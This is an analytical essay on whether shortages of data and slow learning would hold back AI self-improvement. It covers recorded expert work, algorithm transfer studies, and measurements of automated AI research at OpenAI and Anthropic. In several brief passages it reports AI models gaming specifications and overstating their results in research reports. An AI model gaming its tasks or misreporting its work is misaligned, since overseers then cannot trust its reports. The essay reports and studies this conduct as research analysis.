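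An AI can learn much of what it needs for ordinary jobs from people who already do them, without new experiments. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of data shortages, has proposed that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. This would capture 300 years of experience in four months.

At 2,000 working hours a year, the recordings for one job would total about 670,000 hours, or 33 times the 20,000 hours a professional spends in training. That would be enough for an AI that needed 33 times as much experience as a person, but not for one that needed 150 times as much, the rough figure from the earlier experiment with mathematical web pages. Davidson expects a better learning algorithm to have closed this gap by then.

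Bloomberg reported in 2025 that OpenAI paid the bankers in Project Mercury $150 an hour. At that rate, recording 1,000 people for four months would cost about $100 million, and doing the same for each of 500 jobs would cost $50 billion. The actual cost could be much lower, because people would be recorded doing their normal work and the AI company would only have to pay them extra for the recordings. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to prevent an AI company from collecting these recordings.

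However, all 300 years of experience come from the same four months, so the recordings would include thousands of negotiations but almost no disputes over the resulting contracts. Recordings made from September to December would also miss whatever happens only in spring. An AI could fill some of these gaps with older files, but it would have no video of the people who wrote them.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects other delays. He told Transformer that even if everyone at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera and explained their work aloud, the first attempt to use the data would fail. Developers would first need months of recordings, then time to learn how to train on them. Reed thinks such problems could add several years. McIntyre also thinks recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for today's methods. Davidson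 answers that people learn from messy experience too, so an algorithm that learns as well as they do could do the same.

### Companies that will not share

TSMC might also refuse to take part. Davidson treats this as the bigger uncertainty, because a company's private data often gives it an advantage over competitors. If an AI company trains a model on that data and sells the model to everyone, the company that supplied the data loses its advantage. Many AI suppliers now win customers by promising never to train on customer data.

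Davidson gives two reasons why companies might change their minds. First, an AI trained on a company's data could be worth far more to the whole economy than the company's future profits, so the AI developer could offer the company more than those profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. Second, the two could agree that only the company that supplied the data may use the AI trained on it. That company would keep its advantage, and in a competitive industry its rivals would soon have to make similar deals.

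Exclusive deals make learning slower, though, because nobody combines the data. A firm with 50 contract lawyers would need six years and eight months to record as much as 1,000 lawyers could in four months. The firm also can't freely sell its files, because they contain its clients' secrets. Davidson accepts that legal limits on customer data may cause some delays but doubts they will matter much.

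Competition should work well for contract law, which has thousands of firms. It may work badly for the most advanced chips, which only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make. TSMC has little to fear from a small rival that adopts AI first, and it could hold out for a very high price. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, but this guess doesn't cover industries like advanced chipmaking.

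### Self-driving cars as a test

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of slow learning in the real world. As Transformer describes their argument, developers of these cars followed a cycle of practice and improvement similar to AlphaZero's, but it took decades because safety limited how much the cars could learn in each round.

Learned simulators have not removed this problem. Waymo trains its driving system in a simulator that generates camera and laser-scanner data, and Tesla uses one based on video from its customers' cars. Part of the delay may come from the small computers inside the cars and from algorithms that learn less efficiently than people. Better algorithms could help with the inefficient learning.

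Showing that a self-driving car is safe takes time even if the car learns quickly. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That is about 75 million miles more than Waymo's cars have driven on their own. A car that learned faster would need just as many miles for this test because deaths are so rare, although regulators could accept other evidence.

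An AI's work is easier to check in contract law and chip manufacturing than in driving. A lawyer can read an AI's draft before it goes to the client, so the AI can start work while it still makes mistakes. A factory can try new settings on a few wafers before using them on a whole batch. These checks take days or months, so self-driving cars are probably too pessimistic a guide to how fast an AI could learn either job.

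## Whether a better learning algorithm works in every field

A learner that needs fewer records can collect them in less time. The main reply to the claim that knowledge limits self-improvement rests on this. Davidson set out that reply for Forethought in September 2026, in an argument with four premises.

1. Trained models carry little from one field to another, but a learning algorithm that works in one field usually works in very different ones.
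2. During a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers will find an algorithm that learns digital tasks from as little data as a person needs.
3. The algorithm will need about as little data to learn real-world jobs.
4. AI companies will be able to get that much data for most jobs.

If all four are true, AI could learn most jobs within months of finding the algorithm. The argument is about learning, except for the question of whether companies will share their data, which is commercial.

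Davidson's main examples are the Transformer and the human brain. Google researchers built the Transformer for translation, but its use spread far beyond that. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, yet people use it to learn string theory. Davidson thinks AI companies are much better placed than evolution to find a general learner, because they can aim for transfer between fields, measure it and correct their mistakes. Patel adds that developers first worked on reasoning models using school mathematics and simple programming, and that these models are now useful in many other fields.

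### Four routes to human sample efficiency

Davidson proposes four ways an AI could come to need as little data as a person.

- **Training from scratch.** The brain shows that learning from a person's amount of data is possible, and a software intelligence explosion would fit many years of research into one.
- **In-context learning.** Davidson expects this to need "neuralese", in which a model keeps its working notes as internal numbers instead of words. It could then form new concepts on the job.
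- **Synthetic data.** An AI could produce a lot of practice material from a few real records, or from detailed simulations of the work.
- **New paradigms.** If current deep learning can't become efficient enough, AI researchers could search for alternatives in parallel.

Davidson is unsure about training from scratch because it is unclear how much its sample efficiency has improved so far. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* doubts that it has improved much and credits most recent progress to better data. One piece of evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't copy training tricks that way, so they would find it harder to catch up if the tricks mattered most. This evidence about past progress is indirect, and the experiments that cut data needs 5-fold and 17-fold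 suggest there is room for further improvement.

In-context learning is a less certain route, because the trained model itself does the learning. If trained models generalise badly, they might also learn badly in fields unlike those they trained on. Forethought acknowledges that this is an in-between case, and thinks this route may take changes to the network as large as the introduction of the Transformer.

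Some researchers are looking for new paradigms. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes JEPA, a design promoted by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. JEPA predicts a compressed summary of what will happen instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen. For now, planning with such predictions works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

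### Counting the failures

The Transformer is famous partly because it works in so many fields, so judging algorithms by the famous ones is likely to overstate how widely a typical new algorithm works. A fair test should start with a list of proposed algorithms and count the failures too.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer with the same code and training method. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the random differences between training runs. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) did the same for 20 newer changes. Only two passed a strict statistical test in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and training with one of those two broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion.

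Image recognition has had similar problems. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took models that scored between 57% and 83% on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and tested them on six practical collections, including pictures from satellites and wildlife cameras. On several of these, the models with higher ImageNet scores were not consistently better.

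Most of the modified networks still worked but lost their advantage over the alternatives, and Davidson's argument depends on that advantage carrying over. An algorithm that learns programming from as little data as a person needs is of limited help to a law firm if it needs a thousand times as much to learn contracts. However, the changes in these studies produced small gains to begin with. An algorithm that cut data needs a thousandfold could lose most of its advantage in a new field and still be far better than today's.

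### How much data the successes needed

When Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the Transformer to images in 2020, it did slightly worse than older image networks after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. It overtook them only after training on much larger collections, of 14 million to 300 million pictures. The older networks were built on the useful assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which the Transformer had to learn from data. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook got competitive results from ImageNet alone, partly by altering the pictures during training and having the Transformer learn from an older network. So the algorithm did transfer to images, but it needed either far more data or more work specific to images to do well.

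AlphaZero also needed tens of millions of practice games for each board game it learned. Reinforcement learning algorithms have usually needed retuning as well. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, adjusting an algorithm's settings to move it from video games to robots takes substantial effort, expertise and computation. The same paper presents a version of Dreamer that handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, which shows that researchers can reduce this problem. Retuning matters most where practice is slow, because a chip factory can't repeat three months of production for each new setting, while a developer can restart a video game thousands of times.

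Davidson's best evidence is human learning, the only known algorithm that needs little data in almost every field. There are three reasons to be careful with this evidence.

People have adapted their fields to suit human learners. They invented notation, textbooks and apprenticeships, and dropped methods that nobody could teach. An AI with different strengths might find the same material harder to learn.

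The brain may also have useful biases built in. Newborns only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face, and an early interest in people probably helps a child learn to negotiate. Developing an algorithm on programming problems would not select for such a bias.

Finally, human learning developed in the physical world, among other people, and later turned out to work for mathematics. Davidson's argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from digital tasks to messier physical and social ones. A learner that copes with weather, animals and rivals may find algebra fairly simple, but success at algebra is weaker evidence that a learner can handle physical and social tasks.

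### Developing on some tasks and testing on others

Davidson suggests that researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on other digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and repeat until they find one that transfers well. For example, they might develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and an old government computer system.

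Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) have tried part of this. They used a neural network as the rule for how a game-playing agent learns from experience. The network started with random parameters. Many agents used it to learn 57 Atari games, and the researchers repeatedly adjusted it to make the agents perform better. They then used the finished rule, unchanged, to train new agents on games not used to develop it. It matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several sets of games, including ones with very different controls and images. Developing the rule on more varied games improved it further.

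This is good evidence for Davidson. The learning rule was itself a trained network, so a trained network can transfer well when it has learned how to learn. But every test was a computer game with a score, and each new agent still had to learn its game from the beginning. The experiment showed that a good learning rule transferred, but not that it needed as little experience as a person does.

A less encouraging test had AI agents write the algorithms. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed parts of working machine-learning programs, such as the formula that measures a model's errors, and asked agents to write replacements. The researchers let the agents try their ideas on some datasets, then tested the results on hidden ones. Three open models produced working code in only 52% to 66% of attempts. Based on the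 ratings, the standard human-written algorithms would beat the best agent's in about 64% of comparisons on the datasets the agents could see and 70% on the hidden ones.

So the best agent had partly fitted its algorithms to the data it could see, though one weaker agent did relatively better on the hidden datasets. All three models date from 2025, and leading models have since become much better at research.

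Goldie and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the agent's instructions 30 times, guided by results on hidden datasets. In one version, every rewrite used the same task, and in another, each used a different task. Based on the ratings, instructions developed on 30 tasks would win about 64% of comparisons with those developed on one. In areas of machine learning not used in development, they would win about 56%, and the margins of error overlapped. Variety seems to help, as Davidson expects, but it helped less in areas further from the development tasks.

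There is also a statistical problem with repeating the procedure. If researchers keep whichever algorithm does best on the test tasks, some of its lead will be luck. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a standard bound that can show how much luck to allow for. With scores between 0 and 1:

largest likely overestimate = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

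- M is the number of algorithms the researchers choose between.
- n is the number of independent test results for each algorithm.
- δ is the accepted chance that the true overestimate is larger.

If researchers use 10,000 test questions to choose from a million algorithms, there is at most a 5% chance that the test overestimates the chosen algorithm's accuracy by more than 0.03. This supports Goldblum and colleagues' view that choosing between many learning algorithms adds little error.

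But Davidson's procedure has to predict how an algorithm will do in a new field, so n should be the number of fields. With 20 test fields the bound is 0.65, which guarantees almost nothing, and with 500 it is 0.13. Real overestimates are usually much smaller than the bound. Even so, the calculation suggests that a company should test in hundreds of different fields, and that thousands of extra questions in the same few fields can't substitute for this. The calculation also assumes that the new fields come from the same pool as the test fields, and testing on 500 kinds of office software may reveal little about how an algorithm would do in a chip factory.

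### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that all learning algorithms do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. For yes-or-no questions, each gets 50% of unseen cases right on average. This seems at first to rule out a universal learner.

Suppose a learner knows whether courts enforced three contract clauses and has to predict the ruling on a fourth. If every combination of four rulings is equally likely, the first three contain no information about the fourth. Any method of prediction will then be right half the time.

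Real courts don't rule at random, so the theorem has little force here. It averages over every possible problem, and almost all of those are random noise. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by 11 bits or more, however long the strings are. Real-world data can usually be shortened a great deal because it contains patterns.

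They also found that networks designed for one field can learn patterns from another. They arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, as images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks learned well enough for the researchers to prove that they would beat guessing on new cases. Language models also favoured simple sequences of numbers over complicated ones, even before training.

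The theorem therefore doesn't prevent one algorithm from learning both contract law and chip manufacturing, since both contain regular patterns. But beating guesswork is a much lower standard than learning as fast as a person. Fields also contain details that no general pattern determines, such as whether a country requires 30 or 60 days' notice to end a lease. Every learner has to get these from data. People learn these details too, so the details don't stop an AI from matching human sample efficiency, but they limit how far it could exceed it.

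A related theorem, which matters more in practice, is that for every learner there is some problem on which it fails and another learner succeeds. Goldie and colleagues saw a mild form of this when the ranking of algorithms often changed between datasets within the same task. An AI could deal with this by keeping several algorithms and choosing between them for each new field, but it would need a little data from the field to make the choice.

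### Simulating a field nobody has shown the AI

Sceptics argue that the plan to develop a learner inside a data centre is circular. As Transformer summarises the objection, a model can't create realistic practice for a setting it doesn't understand, and it won't understand the setting until it has data from it.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Reed notes that on one well-known programming test, human maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that automatic graders accepted. An AI that improved itself against simulated tests of law or management could similarly learn to pass them with poor work and have no way of noticing.

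Reed also argues that some of the necessary information doesn't exist before an AI starts working. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that markets reveal what people know and want through what they buy and sell. If customers haven't yet faced a choice, no simulator, however intelligent, can look up what they would choose.

These are strong objections to the idea that an AI could become an expert lawyer by practising only with simulated clients. They are weaker against Davidson, who expects the AI to leave the data centre as a fast learner and then study real contracts. Davidson also points out that companies would have some information about real jobs from the internet, paid experts and customers.

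Reed replies that researchers have to decide which of two learning algorithms is better, and doubts they could without a varied supply of real problems, which evolution had. But Reed may be expecting too much of the simulation. Invented clients don't have to behave like real ones, as long as the algorithm that learns fastest about them also learns fastest about real clients. Researchers could make some clients dishonest, some forgetful and some likely to change their minds halfway through, so that only an adaptable learner would do well with all of them.

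The circle returns in a narrower form when researchers don't know what makes a job hard. They can build late feedback or missing records into simulated tasks because they already know about those difficulties. But if learning to run a chip factory depends on a difficulty that nobody outside the factory has noticed, simulated tasks will include it only by luck. A few real jobs among the tests would help reveal such gaps, so those jobs are important to Davidson's plan even though it includes only a small number of them.

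Reed is right that sample efficiency is useless where there is no data, but this is true of fewer cases than the essay implies. It applies to questions nobody has investigated, such as how an untested drug affects people, but not to law or factory engineering, where people produce relevant data every working day. Reed also used board games to argue that models can write good advice about an activity without being able to do it. Leading models have recently improved at Earthborne Rangers, which weakens that argument, although they had to practise, as Reed would expect.

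### What would decide the question

Patel suggests some measures of learning that don't depend on how an AI works. One is how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, and another is whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Both would show how well an AI learns or reasons from limited material, but not whether an AI that learns games quickly would also learn jobs quickly.

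A direct test would compare how much data an AI and a person need to learn two kinds of field, such as law and factory engineering. Researchers would freeze an algorithm developed only on digital tasks, then give it the records of a new lawyer's first year, about 2,000 hours of work with the senior lawyers' corrections. Other lawyers would grade its contracts without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would do the same with a factory engineer's first year. The records should be private, so that the AI couldn't have trained on them before. Researchers would also test a second AI with the same general knowledge but an older algorithm, to measure how much of the result came from better learning.

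If Davidson is right, an AI that learns new games from as little experience as a person needs will also need about as much experience as a person in the law firm and the factory. If it needed a hundred times as much there, the sceptics would be right that efficiency on digital tasks doesn't carry over. If it did well in the law firm but badly in the factory, the algorithm would transfer to office work, but the slow collection of physical experience would still limit how fast it learned physical work.

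## How much outside knowledge AI research needs

Davidson's argument starts from AI systems that are already excellent at AI research. If AI research is one narrow field, a system could master it first, use it to build a better learner, and learn fields such as contract law and chip manufacturing later. But if AI research depends on knowledge from many other fields, or on experience that nobody has recorded, the slow learning comes before self-improvement has properly started.

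### Patel's comparison with mathematics

In the November 2026 essay on AI development, Patel compares AI research with mathematics. AI's weakness at inventing new theories matters to mathematicians, because they study most problems in the hope of understanding something larger. But AI companies want cheaper training or better models, and they will use a change that works even if nobody can explain why. Patel adds that the past decade and a half of deep learning needed little new theory.

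AI research also has measures of success that a computer can check. In pretraining, the main one is held-out loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it never trained on. An agent can change one detail of a small training run, repeat the run and see whether the loss fell.

Patel thinks such a field rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring areas, and gives the Transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him it could have been invented two years earlier, because many researchers already saw attention as a good way to pass information along a long text. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had used attention for translation in 2014, and in 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues had built image networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. The Transformer combined attention with these shortcuts. Its inventors trained the smaller version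 in 12 hours on eight graphics chips, so a company with 8,000 of them could have tried 2,000 combinations of known parts in a day.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has seen this kind of search succeed on a small scale. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he spent months tuning the training of a GPT-2 model by hand, then left an agent to work on it overnight. The agent found improvements he had missed, including some that affected each other. Karpathy expects less from agents where results are harder to measure.

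Patel and Han found that better data contributed more to pretraining than better recipes did. This could weaken Patel's case, because if experts in medicine and law had produced that data, an automated AI researcher would need their help. But Patel says the main improvements were better filters and ways to make synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers developed without expertise in any other field. Someone who builds a filter for web pages can test whether it improves the trained model without understanding the pages.

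This evidence comes from public pretraining datasets and doesn't cover the records that AI companies buy from lawyers and bankers. The data improvements that need no outside expertise may therefore be only part of what made current models useful.

Patel doesn't expect the first automated researchers to be good at other jobs. Patel also considers GPT-6 a narrow system, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did in 2020. If automated researchers produced another improvement of that size, the resulting models would be better at law and factory work too, even though the researchers knew little about either.

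### Wu's objection

In a reply to the essay, posted on the social network X, Cindy Wu argued that someone has to define a measure before an AI can improve on it. If the definition is careless, a model can score well without doing what people wanted, and the damage is hard to repair later. Developers therefore need data and practice environments that turn a vague aim, such as good legal advice, into something they can score safely. Wu considers this most of the work of building general AI, and thinks Patel skips it by assuming that AI will automate the data.

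The Transformer illustrates Wu's point. Its inventors could tell it worked by comparing its output with existing human translations. A contract is harder to score. If a program counts the risks a draft covers, a model can score well by adding a clause for every possible risk, producing a contract that no client would sign.

Patel argues that some good measures already exist, including held-out loss, which developers already try to reduce in pretraining, and the number of open mathematical problems a model can solve. Patel also argues that a real advance in learning improves many different scores, so researchers don't have to rely on any single one.

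Held-out loss may still miss a lot. If contracts make up a thousandth of the held-out text, predicting them 10% better lowers the total loss by about a hundredth of a percent, which could easily be smaller than the random differences between training runs. Researchers can measure loss on contracts separately if they have some the model hasn't seen, but they can't use text to test knowledge that people never wrote down.

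In August 2026, an Anthropic experiment showed how much AI agents can improve another model when people define the benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in the model. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and kept those that worked. They improved the scores on all ten benchmarks without making the model worse overall. On average, their best method overtook experienced researchers' proposals within six hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. However, the results are useful only as far as the benchmarks reflect the behaviour people want, and people still have to maintain the benchmarks.

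Even a precise score can be a poor guide. In the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers asked three models to reduce the time a network needs to learn to classify small pictures with 94% accuracy on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 was the best at both this and specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. A better researcher can also be better at finding loopholes, so improving the agents doesn't by itself solve Wu's problem.

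Wu's objection applies less to research on learning itself. Developers can measure how many examples a new algorithm needs to reach a given score on hundreds of existing tasks, and an algorithm that cheats on some of them will usually do worse on others. They need a good measure of legal work only when they want the resulting AI to practise law.

### Reed's list of skills

Reed told Transformer that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion at its very first step, because an AI needs data to master AI research. People learn the necessary skills on the job:

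- writing clean code and designing experiments
- research taste, which is the judgment of which ideas are worth pursuing
- coordinating dozens of research projects at once
- improving the systems that produce training data
- running computing clusters the size of small cities, and making the chips that go into them

Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has run.

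In *The Goodhart Singularity*, however, Reed treats coding as an exception to the shortage of data. A model that learns to predict code is learning to write it, because a program's text is the program itself, while a biography of a president only describes the job. Reed also notes that Anthropic gets useful data by using its own products. Reed's concession about coding helps Patel's case, because much of AI research is coding.

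AI companies also own the records that Reed thinks are missing elsewhere. They have code, experiment results and staff messages, and they can question their own experts. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For every 1,000 researchers, that makes 45,600 hours of work a day, more than twice the 20,000 hours a professional spends in training. Agents do some of this work badly, but a researcher's corrections are the kind of feedback a trainee learns from.

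The skills on Reed's list differ a lot in how quickly they give feedback. Code either runs or fails within minutes, and a small experiment may take a few hours. Running a cluster also gives frequent feedback. Meta reported in 2024 that one training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and that only three of the interruptions needed much manual work.

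Learning to judge which ideas will work in the largest models takes longer. A change can succeed in a small model and fail in a bigger one, as happened with one of the modified Transformers. If a full-size run takes three months, and each run depends on the last, researchers get four results a year. An AI could learn from the records of past full-size runs, but a company has few of them, and a new design may behave differently.

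Chip manufacturing is a weaker example for Reed's purpose, because an AI in a software intelligence explosion doesn't have to know how to make more chips. Lacking that knowledge would limit progress later, when better software alone no longer brought large gains.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Longer tasks had become less of an obstacle, since agents were 43% less likely to succeed on them than on the shorter ones in March, but only 24% less likely in October.

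The results varied much more by type of work. The table also includes two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same study.

| Type of work | Tasks agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
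| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These figures give Wu some support, because agents usually fail at building environments for training and evaluation, which Wu considers the central work. Reed can point to the low success rates for launching runs and for the code that runs finished models. That code has to fit the company's particular chips and software, and only the engineers who maintain them may have some of the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's breakdown doesn't show whether agents failed because they lacked such knowledge or because they made ordinary programming mistakes.

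Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the tasks are not a random sample of AI research. OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Such changes could distort the trend in either direction. For example, if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate understates how much the agents have improved.

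People still chose most of the research directions. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing a direction to communicating the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agent use had grown across the stages of research since January, but that agents still rarely did high-level planning. When OpenAI asked its pretraining researchers, they credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

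Their answers were different for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. Interviews are a weak measure of credit, but these suggest that agents had begun to help with the ideas as well as the code.

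### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be bad at finding new paradigms. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested a smaller kind of invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

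Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Knowing the idea probably helped them, though they may also have been better at research. Their remaining failures show that, as with the TEA laser, reading about a method isn't always enough to make it work. The missing knowledge is from within machine learning, however, so a model could presumably get it by running more experiments or learning from the people who built the method.

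Jaffe and Sherburn tested research taste more directly in *TasteVal*, also published in October. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't decide the result. They compared the model with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, so it needed less than half as much for a comparable result.

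That is strong evidence against the idea that research judgment always takes years of human experience. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend they would have matched the experts' best attempts only three or four months before Opus 5.5.

An earlier test had a much worse result. For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave two agents the main question of one unpublished paper each and six days to write their own paper. The people who wrote the originals reviewed the agents' work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did the reading, the programming and hundreds of experiments without help.

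The agents failed mainly at judgment. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious goals on the first day and spent less than half their $3,000 budgets. When their own automatic reviews found serious problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but these faults are specific enough for another reader to check.

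The two results don't necessarily conflict. TasteVal used a newer model and measured how efficiently it reached a result. The other test required the agents to decide what would count as an interesting result and when to abandon a plan. OpenAI's researchers similarly value the agents highly but still think people are better at choosing promising directions, although one admitted having no confidence that people would keep this advantage.

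Leading models also fall short on less academic work. In November, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's capabilities index.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Success rates on separate tasks don't show how much faster a whole company advances, so the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush and two colleagues published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

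METR had access to staff surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing use, and conducted about 15 interviews. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

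METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few contributions entirely by itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, in a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

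METR also looked for anything that might stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, including a shortage of data, and found no evidence of a serious obstacle. This favours Patel, but METR wasn't confident about it, having changed its mind several times as it learned more. Its index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might not reveal a problem if Anthropic's models were improving quickly at programming but slowly at client negotiations. Outsiders can't examine the case closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

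### What the uneven results imply

Anthropic staff thought AI had sped up their own work far more than the company's overall progress. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a standard formula known as Amdahl's law shows how a large improvement in some tasks could produce a small one overall:

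overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With s equal to 12, an overall speed-up of 2 requires p to be about 0.55. If agents then did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to 2.2. If they instead made the other 45% twice as fast, it would rise to 3.7. The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another, which is only partly true of research, and it leaves out limits on computing power.

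John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, said in a discussion with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that researchers keep getting held up where models are weakest, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make them 100 times as productive. This supports Reed's view that AI research needs many different skills. A model that monitors training runs almost perfectly is of limited use if people still have to choose the goals, build the tests and repair the serving code.

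But most of these weak points are in AI research and software engineering, so they are little evidence that an AI must learn many other fields first. An AI company can use its own engineers, records and computers to teach its agents skills such as launching a training run, and the agents practise there every day. The uneven results suggest that Reed is right about how many skills are involved, but Patel may still be right that a company can teach most of them without outside help.

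Building training environments is a partial exception, because some fields, such as contract law, require a specialist. Automated researchers could therefore become very good at designing learning algorithms and still need lawyers to judge whether the resulting AI is good at law.

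## What learning rates imply for the speed of self-improvement

An AI that has mastered AI research could plausibly take anywhere from days to thousands of years to learn a field such as law, depending mostly on how much experience it needs compared with a person.

### A worked calculation

The figures here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a person needs 10,000 hours of experience to become an expert in contract law, and a company records 1,000 lawyers for 40 hours a week. If the AI needs m times as much experience as a person, then:

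weeks of recording = (10,000 × m) ÷ (1,000 × 40)

| Experience the AI needs | Hours of recordings | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a person | 10,000 | About two days |
| 150 times as much | 1.5 million | Nine months |
| 1,000 times as much | 10 million | 4.8 years |
| 1 million times as much | 10 billion | 4,800 years |

The multiple of 150 comes roughly from the experiment with mathematical web pages. The multiple of a million is between the figures for Waymo and Tesla, compared with a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice. Using the earlier estimate of 20,000 hours for professional training would double every time in the table.

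Adding workers helps as much as improving the algorithm. With 100,000 lawyers, the time falls from 4.8 years to two and a half weeks. A large profession could supply that many people, but there are too few specialists who run the most advanced chip factories.

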